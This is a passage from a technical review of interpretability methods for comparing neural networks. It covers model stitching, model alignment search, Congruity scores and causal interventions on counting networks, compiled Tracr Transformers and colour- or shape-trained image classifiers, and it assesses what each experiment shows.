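With R = 0.04, D = 0.01 and κ = 2, for example, the stitched network's error is at most 0.16.

D is related to kernel alignment, which measures how nearly proportional two networks' kernel matrices are. A kernel matrix records the inner product of a network's activations for every pair of inputs. Both D and kernel alignment depend on how much the main patterns of variation in the two networks overlap. But D does not depend on how strong each pattern is in the sender's activations, because a linear stitch can rescale the pattern.

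The bound guarantees that a close direct match gives a low stitching error, provided κ isn't too large, but κ can be very large for a stack of layers. If each of ten layers can double a difference, the stack could multiply it by up to 1,024, and the guarantee would be nearly useless. The paper also points out that a low stitching error doesn't guarantee a close direct match. The perfect stitch from the frequency-21 clock to the frequency-17 pizza is an extreme case of this.

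A low bound still can't show that two networks share an algorithm, because R, D and κ don't depend on the steps that produced the activations. For example, D is zero when Ann is the sender and Bill is the receiver.

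## Counting networks: stitching compared with causal transfer

A stitched network never runs the sender's later layers, so stitching can't show whether the sender uses the information the stitch takes from it. Grant's method, model alignment search, adds this check. Grant tried it on small networks trained to count and compared it with an ordinary stitch, a direct linear map between the networks' activations.

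### Four counting tasks

In each task, a network reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. The sequence begins with B, followed by 1 to 20 demonstration tokens (D) and a trigger token (T). The network must then produce the right number of response tokens (R) and finish with E.

| Task | Responses required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Object | One per demonstration; demonstrations come in three kinds | B D₃ D₁ T R R E |
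| Same-Object | One per demonstration; the token C serves for both | B C C T C C E |
| Modulo | The remainder after dividing the number of demonstrations by 4 | B D D D D D D T R R E |
| Rounding | The number of demonstrations, rounded to the nearest multiple of 3 | B D D D D T R R R E |

Grant used three kinds of network: GRUs, LSTMs and Transformers. GRUs and LSTMs are recurrent, meaning they process one token at a time and store all they retain from earlier tokens in one list of numbers, the hidden state. Transformers can access every earlier token. All the networks were more than 99.99% accurate. In the Transformers' training data, each token in the demonstration phase had a 20% chance of being a "void" token that wasn't included in the count, so the networks couldn't determine the number from the trigger's position.

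### How the networks count

The evidence about their algorithms comes mainly from Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared similar networks with three programs. The Up-Down program records which phase it is in and keeps one count, which goes up with each demonstration and down with each response. It stops when the count reaches zero. The Up-Up program counts demonstrations and responses separately and stops when the two counts are equal. The third program gives each demonstration a value of 1 and each response a value of −1, and at every step it adds up the values for the whole sequence again instead of keeping a running count.

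The researchers used interchange interventions to find out which program a network resembles. They replaced part of the network's activations on one sequence with the matching part from another, and checked whether the output changed as the program predicted. A set of individual neurons rarely corresponds to a variable in the program. Two neurons in one LSTM closely tracked the count, but swapping their values between sequences gave the predicted output only 39.9% of the time. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a rotation of the hidden state after which a few coordinates should hold the variable.

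In GRUs and LSTMs trained on the Multi-Object task, the variables of the Up-Down program transferred better than those of the Up-Up program. A plot of one GRU's hidden state fits this result. The state moved along a line during the demonstrations, jumped sideways at the trigger, and moved in the opposite direction during the responses. The count isn't a perfectly clean variable, though, because transfers failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart.

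Same-Object GRUs are harder to classify. With a rotation, neither Up-Down nor Up-Up fitted them well, and a new program based on plots of their hidden states reached only 58.1%. With a more general linear map, both Up-Down and Up-Up scored above 95%, although they are different programs. Grant and colleagues point out that the count in Up-Down is the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, so a linear map can compute it from them.

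The Transformers work differently. When the researchers replaced a Transformer's latest hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence, it still gave its original answer in 96.4% of trials, so it can't have been relying on a running count in that state. The researchers also proved that attention can pass a running count along by only one step per layer, so two layers are too few to count to 20 this way. Interventions based on the third program gave the predicted output in 80.0% of trials, and in 93.5% for Transformers trained with void tokens. The gap suggests that Transformers trained without them relied partly on position.

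These networks meet the requirements for ground truth to different degrees. The contrast between recurrent networks and Transformers has the strongest support, a proof about the architecture. The evidence that Multi-Object GRUs keep a count doesn't depend on stitching, but it comes from the same kind of intervention that model alignment search uses, so it can't fully validate that method. For Same-Object GRUs, the experiments found no rotation under which these programs fit the networks well, but they don't identify the algorithm the networks use.

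### Transferring one variable

Model alignment search extends distributed alignment search to two networks. It transfers a variable, such as the count, from a sender A to a receiver B as follows.

1. Give each network its own trainable rotation and scaling factor, written together as R_A and R_B.
2. Reserve the first few rotated coordinates of each network as a shared subspace.
3. Run the two networks on different sequences and stop each one at a random step.
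4. Replace the receiver's shared coordinates with the sender's, then undo the receiver's rotation.
5. Let the receiver continue, and compare its output with the counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it should do if only the chosen variable had changed.
6. Train the rotations to make the two match, with both networks frozen.

If h_A and h_B are the two hidden states, the receiver continues from

h_new = R_B⁻¹ [ (I − D) R_B h_B + D R_A h_A ]

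where D keeps the shared coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The score is the share of new interventions after which the whole output is correct.

For example, suppose the receiver has read B D D D, so its count is 3, and the sender has read B D D D D D D T R, so its count is 5. Transferring only the count should give the receiver a count of 5 but leave it in the demonstration phase. If it then reads two more demonstrations and the trigger, it should produce seven responses. Transferring the whole state would instead put it in the response phase, with five responses to go.

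For example, a receiver with two neurons might store its count along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and its phase, which is −1 for demonstrations, along (−0.8, 0.6). At a count of 3 during the demonstrations, its hidden state is (2.6, 1.8), which the rotation turns into (3, −1). Replacing the 3 with the sender's count of 5 and rotating back gives (3.8, 3.4).

Training covers four transfers: A into B, B into A, and each network into itself. Transfers from A into itself run A's own later layers, which stitching leaves out. Requiring transfer to work in both directions also matters, because a linear stitch from a frequency-21 clock into a frequency-17 pizza can work perfectly in the ideal case, but one in the opposite direction gets at most 51% of sums right without an added constant.

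### Where a stitch succeeds and the stricter test fails

Grant first transferred all the information that affects behaviour. This generally worked between recurrent networks, in line with earlier stitching results, but it is weak evidence that they share an algorithm. To give one response for each of up to 20 demonstrations, a network needs to distinguish only about 40 situations: 20 possible counts before the trigger and 20 possible numbers of remaining responses after it. Every recurrent network that solves the task must distinguish these situations, so the transfer mainly tests whether a rotation can convert one network's code into the other's.

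Transferring only the count is a stricter test than stitching. It worked between Multi-Object GRUs but failed if either network was a Same-Object GRU. Stitching with a direct linear map did transfer the count from Same-Object GRUs. From that result alone, a researcher would have concluded that these networks have a count, even though they failed the stricter test.

Grant suggests how this could happen, using a hypothetical network with three coordinates. The coordinate z holds the number of demonstrations, and y holds a nonlinear code for the number of responses. The network stops when y reaches a boundary that depends on z. The third coordinate, x, does not affect the network's behavior, but anyone who reads x and z can calculate the count as 2z − x.

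The formula 2z − x gives the number of responses still to come if x is the total number of demonstrations and responses so far. After five demonstrations and two responses, z is 5 and x is 7, so three responses remain. A linear stitch can send this value to a receiver that stores a count, although the sender never uses such a count.

The coordinate x lies in the sender's behavioural null space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, define this as the set of changes v that never alter a network's later computation. In the notation for stitching,

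A₂(h + v) = A₂(h) for every activation h under consideration

The stitch can respond to such changes, so B₂(s(h + v)) can differ from B₂(s(h)). In the example, raising x from 7 to 8 doesn't change the sender's behaviour, but the stitch then sends a count of 2 instead of 3.

A transfer within the sender shows the problem. Suppose we want to replace its count of 3 with 1. If the rotation uses 2z − x as the shared coordinate, the exchange changes z from 5 to 4.2 and x from 7 to 7.4. The network does not use x, so it behaves as if it had received about four demonstrations and gives about two more responses when it should give one more.

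A more general linear map can avoid this failure by using 2z − x as one coordinate and x − z, the number of responses so far, as another. Reducing the first by 2 while holding the second fixed gives z = 3 and x = 5, and the network correctly gives one more response. This would explain why Same-Object GRUs fit the Up-Down program with general linear maps but not with rotations, although Grant didn't test whether these GRUs work like the hypothetical network.

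### Transfer between tasks and architectures

The method can also compare how networks represent numbers that serve different purposes. Grant trained GRUs on arithmetic sequences such as "3 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13", where the first number is the number of operations that follow. The count in Multi-Object GRUs transferred well to and from the number of operations remaining, but less well to and from the running total. Grant takes this as a sign that the networks represent the two kinds of number differently.

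Part of the difference comes from the range of values, since the running total can reach 20 but there are never more than 10 operations. Limiting the total to between 1 and 10 raised its score considerably, though it stayed below the score for the remaining operations.

Transfer between Transformers at the hidden layer scored only 10.8%. Representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between activations in one network with those in the other, gave 0.80 for such a pair. The low transfer score doesn't show that the Transformers use different algorithms, because the intervention replaces only one token's hidden state, while these networks recompute the count from all the tokens. A stepwise version of the method replaces the states at every step up to the intervention. A stitch acts on every token, so it doesn't have this limitation.

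Transfer between Transformers at the embeddings scored 97.8%. The variable there was the value of the latest token, 1 for a demonstration and −1 for a response. Because there are so few kinds of token to match, a high score is only weak evidence of how the networks add up the values.

### When the alignment map is too flexible

To transfer a specific variable, a researcher needs a hypothesis, because a program has to specify the counterfactual behaviour. If the transfer fails, the networks may work differently, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong variable or too restrictive a map. Success also depends on the map. According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a particular alignment between the network's variables and the algorithm's. *Tracking Equivalent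 Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such alignments aren't unique.

The test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible map aligns the two. They mainly assume that the network solves the task, that its hidden state still determines the input, and that every output can be reached from some hidden state. The map can then identify the input from the hidden state and arrange the exchange so that the network produces the output the algorithm predicts. Lenc and Vedaldi's observation about perfect stitches also relies on the hidden state preserving information about the input.

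The problem also appears in practice. In one task, a network must decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that both contain equal items or both contain unequal items. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy on this task with networks whose weights were random. In another test, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. Nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly even on untrained models, while rotations came close only on a fully trained one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new cases, but these scores came from held-out interventions, so simple memorisation can't explain them.

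Limiting the map to rotations or linear functions helps but doesn't solve the problem, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its thought experiment adds a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Elsewhere, the model has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can combine the two into one coordinate at 45° to each. Exchanging that coordinate then makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses gender for this.

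They call such combinations parasite features. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found these features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The unused coordinate x in Grant's hypothetical network can play the same role. Transfers within each network are therefore a stricter test than stitching, but they don't guarantee that a network normally uses the variable being manipulated.

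Exchanges can also create activations that the network never produces on its own. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common intervention methods. These departures don't undermine claims about a network's behaviour if they stay in the behavioural null space, but they can also activate pathways that normal inputs do not, and produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Adding a training penalty for differences between exchanged and natural activations reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter language model without reducing accuracy.

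Researchers restricted to linear maps could also miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences in nonlinear "onion" representations. It also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction may matter less for those models.

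A useful additional control for stitching would be to change only the sender activity that the stitch reads, then run the sender's own later layers. If the sender's answers stay the same but the hybrid's change, the stitch is using information that the sender ignores.

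## Transformers hard-coded with different programs

Researchers had to infer how the counting networks work from experiments on them. Another approach is to write the algorithm first and build the network from it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), Sun and Toneva built networks this way from six programs for the same task, then tested whether linear comparisons of the networks' activations could tell the programs apart. Their method isn't stitching, but it tests a similar assumption, that networks with similar activations run the same algorithm.

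### Sorting and counting

The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, is a permutation, meaning it contains every number exactly once. Four of the programs begin by sorting the list. The other two, which Sun and Toneva call counting-based, look for repeated numbers.

One of the sorting programs has two steps:

1. Sort the list.
2. Answer yes if odd and even numbers alternate.

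This works because a repeated number would put two odd or two even numbers side by side in the sorted list. Ten different numbers from 1 to 10 must include all of them.

One of the counting programs also has two steps:

1. Replace each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.
2. Answer yes if all the counts are different.

The table shows both programs on lists of four numbers.

| List | Sorted | Odd and even alternate? | Counts of smaller numbers | All different? |
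|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2, 0, 3, 1 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | No | 2, 0, 2, 1 | No |

The sorting and counting programs may be more alike inside a Transformer than they look. Sun and Toneva wrote them in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a Transformer's. RASP handles all positions in a list at once, so it can't sort by swapping neighbours one pair at a time. The sorting example in *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of RASP programs, instead selects numbers by their target positions and moves them all together. A number's target position depends on how many numbers are smaller, and the counting program computes this first. If Sun and Toneva's sorting programs use the same routine, the two kinds of program share this step and differ only in what they do next.

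As the paper describes them, the six programs also don't compute exactly the same function. One sorts the list and checks whether all neighbours differ by the same amount, so it would accept a list of ten 5s. Only ten of the 10 billion possible lists consist of a single repeated number, so this probably has little effect on the results.

### From six programs to 600 networks

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into Transformer weights. A compiled network's algorithm is known for certain, but most of its weights are zero and each variable has its own directions in every layer. Sun and Toneva therefore used the six compiled networks as templates for training more ordinary ones.

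They took the training technique from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024). The technique assigns each component of the template to a component of a new network, then trains the network to meet three requirements. The network must give correct answers. Swapping an assigned component's activations between inputs must have the same effect as swapping those of the matching template component, and swapping any other component's activations must have no effect. Gupta and colleagues added the last requirement because, without it, the unassigned components often influenced the output.

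Sun and Toneva trained 100 networks for each program, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All had at least 96% accuracy, but that figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the mix of permutations and other lists in the test set. Only 0.036% of random lists are permutations, so a network that always output "no" would be right on 99.96% of them.

The paper also doesn't report how often the 600 networks passed the swapping tests, so the algorithm is less certain for Sun and Toneva's trained variants than for the compiled templates. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, trained their main networks until the networks passed every test on held-out data.

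### The Congruity score

To measure the distance between two networks, Sun and Toneva join the activations from all of each network's layers into one vector. They fit a linear map from the first network's vectors to the second's, fit another in the opposite direction, and take the larger of the two errors as the distance. By their definition, neither map may lengthen any activation vector.

Congruity compares the distance between two networks with the distances among variants of each. The comparison matters because networks with the same algorithm also differ, so a distance alone doesn't show whether two networks run different algorithms. Variants generally come from changing parts of a network that don't affect its behaviour, but for the permutation task they are the 100 trained networks for each program.

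1. Draw two variants of network 1 and two of network 2.
2. Check whether the first variant of network 1 is closer to the other variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2.
3. Make the same check starting from network 2.
4. Repeat with new draws, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of checks in which the variant of the same network was closer.

The score is then

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

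If activations can't distinguish the two groups, p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and the score is close to 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, both are 1 and the score is 0.

Scores were high when both networks came from the same program. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. Assuming that the variant of the same network was closer in at least half of the checks, it was closer in about 78.5% of them at a score of 0.43 and about 99.5% at 0.01. If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each sorting program with itself, the average between different sorting programs would be about 0.24.

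The high scores for the same program are weaker evidence than they appear. In those comparisons, all four variants come from the same pool, so there is no reason to expect either candidate to be closer. Even random distances would give a score near 1. Sun and Toneva conclude that the activations of networks with the same program are approximately equivalent under linear transformation, but that doesn't follow from these scores. A better test would compare two pools of networks that different researchers trained independently on the same program.

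The low scores are more informative because a useless distance could not produce them. However, they could reflect any systematic difference between the pools. For example, each new network has at least as many layers and attention heads as its template, so programs that need more layers may have deeper variants.

The formula can also give a high score to two clearly different groups. Suppose network 1's variants are almost identical and lie at the centre of a circle of radius 1, while network 2 has three variants evenly spaced around the edge. Network 1's variants are always closest to each other, so p₁ is 1. Network 2's variants are 1.73 apart but only 1 from the centre, so p₂ is 0. The score is 1, even though the two groups are perfectly distinguishable. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would avoid this.

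### What the variants add to a single fit

Congruity is closer to direct matching in both directions. It doesn't involve a hybrid network, so it can't show whether one network's later layers could use another's activations. In the shop-bill example with the clerks Ann and Bill, predicting Ann's prices from Bill's subtotal would give the larger error. That error would reveal a difference that a successful stitch from Ann to Bill would not.

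The comparison with variants matters more because it includes the same-algorithm baseline that a stitching penalty also needs. An error of 0.2 between two networks is large if variants of the same network differ by 0.05, but unremarkable if they differ by 0.3.

Testing several variants can also reveal accidental matches. A stitch may succeed by using activity that the sender ignores, like the unused coordinate in Grant's hypothetical counting network. If other implementations of the same program lack that activity, the match won't recur in them. A match that holds across many implementations is therefore better evidence about the program than one successful fit. But it is still evidence about activations, and doesn't show that either network uses the matching parts.

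### GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva also tried Congruity on pretrained language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with about 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The task was indirect-object identification, in which a model completes a sentence such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier.

According to earlier studies that Sun and Toneva cite, GPT-2 small and medium solve this task with the same circuit, a set of components that work together. Pythia models of different sizes share a different circuit. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with the outputs those heads produce for a sentence with the names swapped.

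The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, scored higher than the other pairs from different families. Sun and Toneva suggest that the heads that copy the right name to the output may be similar in these models, but they don't explain the exceptions.

These results are a harder test than the same-program scores, since models in one family don't draw their variants from a common pool. But the families also differ in training data and design, and either difference could produce the same pattern. Separating these explanations would require two models from one family with different circuits, or models from different families with the same circuit.

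Sun and Toneva may also have used too few sentences. They used 200, while each layer of GPT-2 small has 768 values per token. If they took only one activation vector from each sentence, an unrestricted linear map could fit almost any targets exactly, as with the token embeddings in modular addition. The limit on lengthening vectors reduces this freedom, but Sun and Toneva don't say whether they tested the maps on new sentences.

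Scores from different experiments also aren't directly comparable. GPT-2 scored 0.48 when Sun and Toneva compared how it predicts next tokens of all kinds with how it identifies parts of speech. This is higher than the average score among the four sorting programs, even though those programs share a subroutine.

### Equivalence at a chosen level

Sun and Toneva call a description of a network's algorithm an interpretation. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To measure how far two interpretations are from being equivalent, they find the distance from each implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest of these distances. If the implementations were the points {1, 2} and {2, 5} on a line, the result would be 3, the distance from 5 to its nearest counterpart, 2.

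The definition depends on a fixed set of variables and on permitted ways of matching them to a network's components. Sun and Toneva prove that without these restrictions, any two networks with the same outputs could count as equivalent, for several reasons:

- At the coarsest level, both networks have the interpretation "turn this input into this output".
- A larger network could run both in parallel and average their answers, so both interpretations would describe it. A third clerk who worked out each bill by Ann's method and Bill's, then averaged the totals, would likewise be following both.
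- If each network has an unused component, an unrestricted map could store all the other network's values there and translate one network's activations into the other's without loss.

Researchers choose the level of comparison when they decide which changes produce a variant. Permitting only changes that preserve the sorted list gives a finer comparison than permitting any change that preserves the final answer.

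The paper also gives mathematical bounds relating this distance to the distance between activations, but they provide little support for the score. Writing d for the distance between activations, the lower bound is

distance between interpretations ≥ (d − S)/(L + 1)

Here S allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for errors in predicting outputs from activations and activations from outputs. L limits how much a change in implementation can affect the activations. A lemma in the same paper shows that d is never larger than S under these assumptions, so the lower bound is never positive and adds nothing, since a distance can't be negative. The upper bound includes the full spread of each set of implementations, so it can stay large even if the two networks' activations match exactly. The evidence for Congruity therefore comes from the experiments.

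### Compiled networks, trained networks and unknown circuits

*Tracr* warns that results from compiled networks don't necessarily carry over to real ones. The variants reduce this problem. Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with their technique had weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks, and that an automatic method for finding circuits behaved similarly on both. But their networks are very small, and each performs only one task. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the intended circuit did affect the output. They say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

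Researchers have no template for training variants of a network whose algorithm is unknown. They must find components that don't matter and alter those, as Sun and Toneva did with the language models. This is easier than finding the smallest complete circuit, but it still requires some knowledge of how the network does the task. The variants are also less diverse, because they all keep the original network's important weights.

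For example, if a researcher altered only the unimportant parts of a network that does modular addition with the clock algorithm, every variant would keep the same frequencies. Two clock networks with different frequencies could then receive a low score, even though they run the same algorithm. Training many clock networks from scratch would give a better sample of implementations, but only if the researcher already knew which networks used the clock algorithm.

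### Stitching the programs

No published study appears to have stitched Transformers hard-coded with different programs. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) comes closest, but it trains a pretrained language model to reproduce a compiled program's activations layer by layer instead of keeping the language model frozen.

The permutation task suggests that a stitch could succeed between programs with a Congruity near zero. Suppose the sender is a counting network that has already computed its answer, and the receiver is the sorting network that checks for alternating odd and even numbers. The stitch feeds into the receiver just after the sorting step. Every permutation of 1 to 10 gives the same sorted list, so if the answer is yes, the stitch can write 1 at the first position, 2 at the second and so on, as the receiver would have done. If the answer is no, the stitch can write any list that doesn't alternate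 between odd and even numbers.

If the sender makes its answer available at every position and the receiver encodes numbers so that an affine map can corrupt the list, the stitch needs only that answer and the position. The hybrid would then answer correctly even though the sender never sorted the list. Direct matching would do worse, because sorted lists with repeats vary and a stitch that acts on each position separately can't reorder the numbers.

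Cutting compiled networks earlier would cause a different problem, because they keep the original numbers available in later layers. A stitch could pass the unsorted list to a receiver that hasn't started sorting, whichever program the sender runs. A useful experiment would therefore cut the receiver after it sorts the list and the sender before it computes its answer. The baseline would be the penalty between variants of the same program, cut at matching steps.

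## Image classifiers trained to use colour or shape

Researchers can choose which part of the input a network is able to use, rather than choosing its program. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained some image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits by shape and others to recognise background colours, then stitched them together. The training images determine which cue each network relies on, but nobody knows the full algorithm that turns the cue into an answer. Networks that start from different cues must differ at least in their early steps, so a successful stitch between them is evidence against inferring a shared algorithm from successful stitching, and perhaps against inferring shared information.

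### The images and the test

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues added backgrounds in ten colours, each standing for one digit, such as red for 0 and green for 1.

| Training set | Images | Label | Cue the network can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digits on the matching colour | Digit | Colour, shape or both |
| Digit | Digits on a random colour | Digit | Shape |
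| Colour | Digits on a random colour | Colour | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | Colour | Colour |
| Greyscale | Ordinary MNIST digits | Digit | Shape |

The main experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, cut before each of its four main blocks or before the final linear layer. The stitch has a normalisation step before and after its matrix. Smith and colleagues count a stitch as successful if the hybrid is at least as accurate as the receiver, which means a penalty of zero or less.

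The first experiment trains and tests the stitch on Correlated images, where either colour or shape is enough to give the correct answer. The main text reports over 98% accuracy for every network on these images, but an appendix lists 97.8% for the Digit network and 68.6% for the Colour-Only network, which was trained on backgrounds without white strokes. The Colour network scored 100%, so stitching it with the Digit network is a fair test. The Colour-Only network does not meet the requirement that both networks do the task equally well.

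### A colour network stitched into a digit network

The Colour network stitched successfully into the Digit network at all five cuts. At the earliest cut, the hybrid classified 99.9% of images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the Digit network alone. The Colour-Only network did equally well as a sender, despite its poor accuracy as a complete network.

The result has two possible explanations. The Colour network's early layers may pass on the digit's shape, even though its later layers ignore it, and the stitch could use that shape information. Alternatively, the stitch could use colour alone and map the code for red to activations that the receiver classifies as 0.

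Images whose colour and shape conflict would distinguish these explanations. For a 0 on a green background, a hybrid should answer 1 if it follows colour and 0 if it follows shape. The Digit images already contain such conflicts because their colours are random, so a hybrid that follows colour alone would get about 10% of the digits right.

Stitching succeeded at every cut partly because of ResNet-18's architecture. In a smaller network modelled on LeNet, an early image classifier, hybrids with a colour sender reached about 77% at the first two cuts, compared with 88.2% for the receiver. At the last two cuts they reached 97% to 98%. VGG19, a 19-layer network without skip connections, gave results closer to ResNet-18's.

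### Senders with no information about shape

To rule out leaked shape information, Smith and colleagues used plain coloured squares instead of digits to train and test a stitch from a Colour-Only sender into a Greyscale receiver. The hybrid had to answer 0 for red, 1 for green and so on. It was right every time at every cut, while the receiver's accuracy on its own digits was 99.0%.

They then replaced the sender's activations with artificial clusters. They drew ten random vectors, one for each class, and made 6,000 training examples per class by adding a little noise to that class's vector. The stitch again matched or exceeded the accuracy of a Digit receiver at every cut.

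Another experiment stitched a network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so the hybrid had to classify a picture of a 7 as an 8, an error the original network was trained to avoid. This worked well at the later cuts, but accuracy on ordinary digits fell at the earlier ones.

Smith and colleagues repeated the tests on larger tasks with ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. One of their datasets, Stylized ImageNet, changes the textures in the ImageNet photographs so that a network has to rely on shapes. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet tend to rely on texture. The table gives the accuracy of each hybrid's first answer at the earliest and latest of six cuts, and the cuts at which the hybrid succeeded.

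| Sender and receiver | Earliest cut | Latest cut | Accuracy needed | Successful cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% | Last four |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% | None |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% | Last four |
| Ten ImageNet classes into birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% | Last one |

In the birdsong case, the receiver had learned to recognise ten birds from spectrograms of their songs. The stitch assigned each of ten kinds of photograph to one of the birds.

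They also joined autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image to a short code and a decoder reconstructs the image from that code. A stitch connected an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on digits. One version paired classes, such as bags with 0s, and trained the hybrid to produce a digit from the paired class. Another paired the codes themselves to minimise the total distance between them. Both versions produced recognisable digits, as did hybrids with an encoder trained on photographs. This is the weakest of Smith and colleagues' evidence, because they judged the pictures by eye and a decoder trained only on digits may produce digits from many codes.

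### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. The stitch has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the required answer. It doesn't matter whether the clusters come from colours, photographs or random numbers.

Suppose a sender's activations are near (2, 0) for red images and (0, 1) for green ones. A receiver's activations are near (1, 1) for a 0 and (1, −1) for a 1. This linear stitch turns red into 0 and green into 1:

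s = [0.5, 1; 0.5, −1]

A slightly unusual red image at (1.9, 0.1) goes to (1.05, 0.85), which is still close to the receiver's code for 0. To swap the labels, one only needs a different matrix:

s′ = [0.5, 1; −0.5, 1]

Now red goes to (1, −1) and green to (1, 1). Neither matrix depends on how the sender separates colours or how the receiver separates digits.

The same construction works for more classes as long as their average activations are linearly independent. At its last cut, ResNet-18 has 512 values for ten classes, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so both have enough dimensions for the averages to be independent. If they are, a linear map can send each class average to any target, just as a stitch can with 59 independent number embeddings.

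Stitching is harder at earlier cuts because the same small matrix acts at every position and the receiver has more processing left to do. This fits the results for clustered noise in the ImageNet receiver, where accuracy was below 5% at the first two cuts, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that. Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training might also make some of the early stitches work.

They tested the explanation by spreading out the noise clusters. For a digit receiver with 98% accuracy, increasing their radius from 0.5 to 1 reduced the hybrid's accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. The drop is small, but it turns a success into a failure by their criterion. A researcher could therefore make random noise look compatible or incompatible with the receiver by adjusting the spread of the clusters.

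### Which results bear on the original claim

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to compare networks that solve the same task. Most of the striking results above change the task, so they don't directly test that kind of comparison. A Greyscale receiver has no correct digit to output for a plain red square, so a stitch that learns to produce a 0 has learned a rule that the experimenters added. The same applies to clustered noise, shifted labels and birdsong.

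These experiments show how much freedom the stitch has. If it can learn any assignment of classes, its success with the usual one is weak evidence that the sender and receiver had anything else in common. Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the task to exclude any information the receiver might have recognised.

The Colour and Digit networks bear more directly on the original claim. The stitched network must still identify the digit in the picture, and both complete networks do this well on Correlated images while relying on different cues. The setting still differs from the original, because Bansal and colleagues didn't give their two networks training sets with different predictive cues. Smith and colleagues reply that training on Correlated images could have produced either network if it had favoured one cue.

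ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet also share their classes, but the two networks aren't equally accurate. On the ordinary photographs used for the stitch, the ImageNet sender alone scored 76.1% and the Stylized receiver 60.2%. The hybrid's accuracy rose towards the sender's as the cut moved later, so its success may reflect the sender's better early features. In the opposite direction, the hybrid scored between 10.6% and 49.2% on the stylised pictures, well above the 7.2% that the ImageNet network achieved alone. Smith and colleagues still counted this as a failure because they used a stricter comparison, with the ImageNet network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

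The usual control with an untrained sender complicates the Colour and Digit result. On Correlated images, stitching an untrained ResNet-18 sender to the Digit receiver also gave higher accuracy than the receiver had on its own, though the gain was smaller than with trained senders. Untrained layers preserve colour information well. A linear classifier identified the colour of plain squares perfectly from the activations of an untrained ResNet-18, even at its last layer.

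This control fails on Correlated images by the standard Bansal and colleagues used to check their stitches, so a researcher applying that standard should not trust the success. Smith and colleagues argue that the method never required the control. Their result is a sound counterexample to inferring a shared cue from a low penalty alone. It is weaker evidence against inferring a shared cue from a low penalty when untrained senders fail. They report such a failure for VGG19 on the Digit images, where an untrained sender's accuracy fell with depth.

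The experiments also undermine the use of negative penalties to rank networks. Stitching Colour-Only into Digit raised the receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and stitching Digit into Colour-Only raised it from 68.6% to 98.5%, which would imply that each network has better features than the other. Even stitching Digit into itself raised its accuracy to 99.5%, so part of the gain comes from the stitch adapting to Correlated images.

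*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore compares each hybrid with self-stitched versions of both original networks, which have the same extra layer. This control accounts for the layer's capacity, but it wouldn't reveal the difference between colour and shape, because the Colour sender's 99.9% is still higher than the Digit network's self-stitched 99.5%.

### Earlier warnings about distant layers

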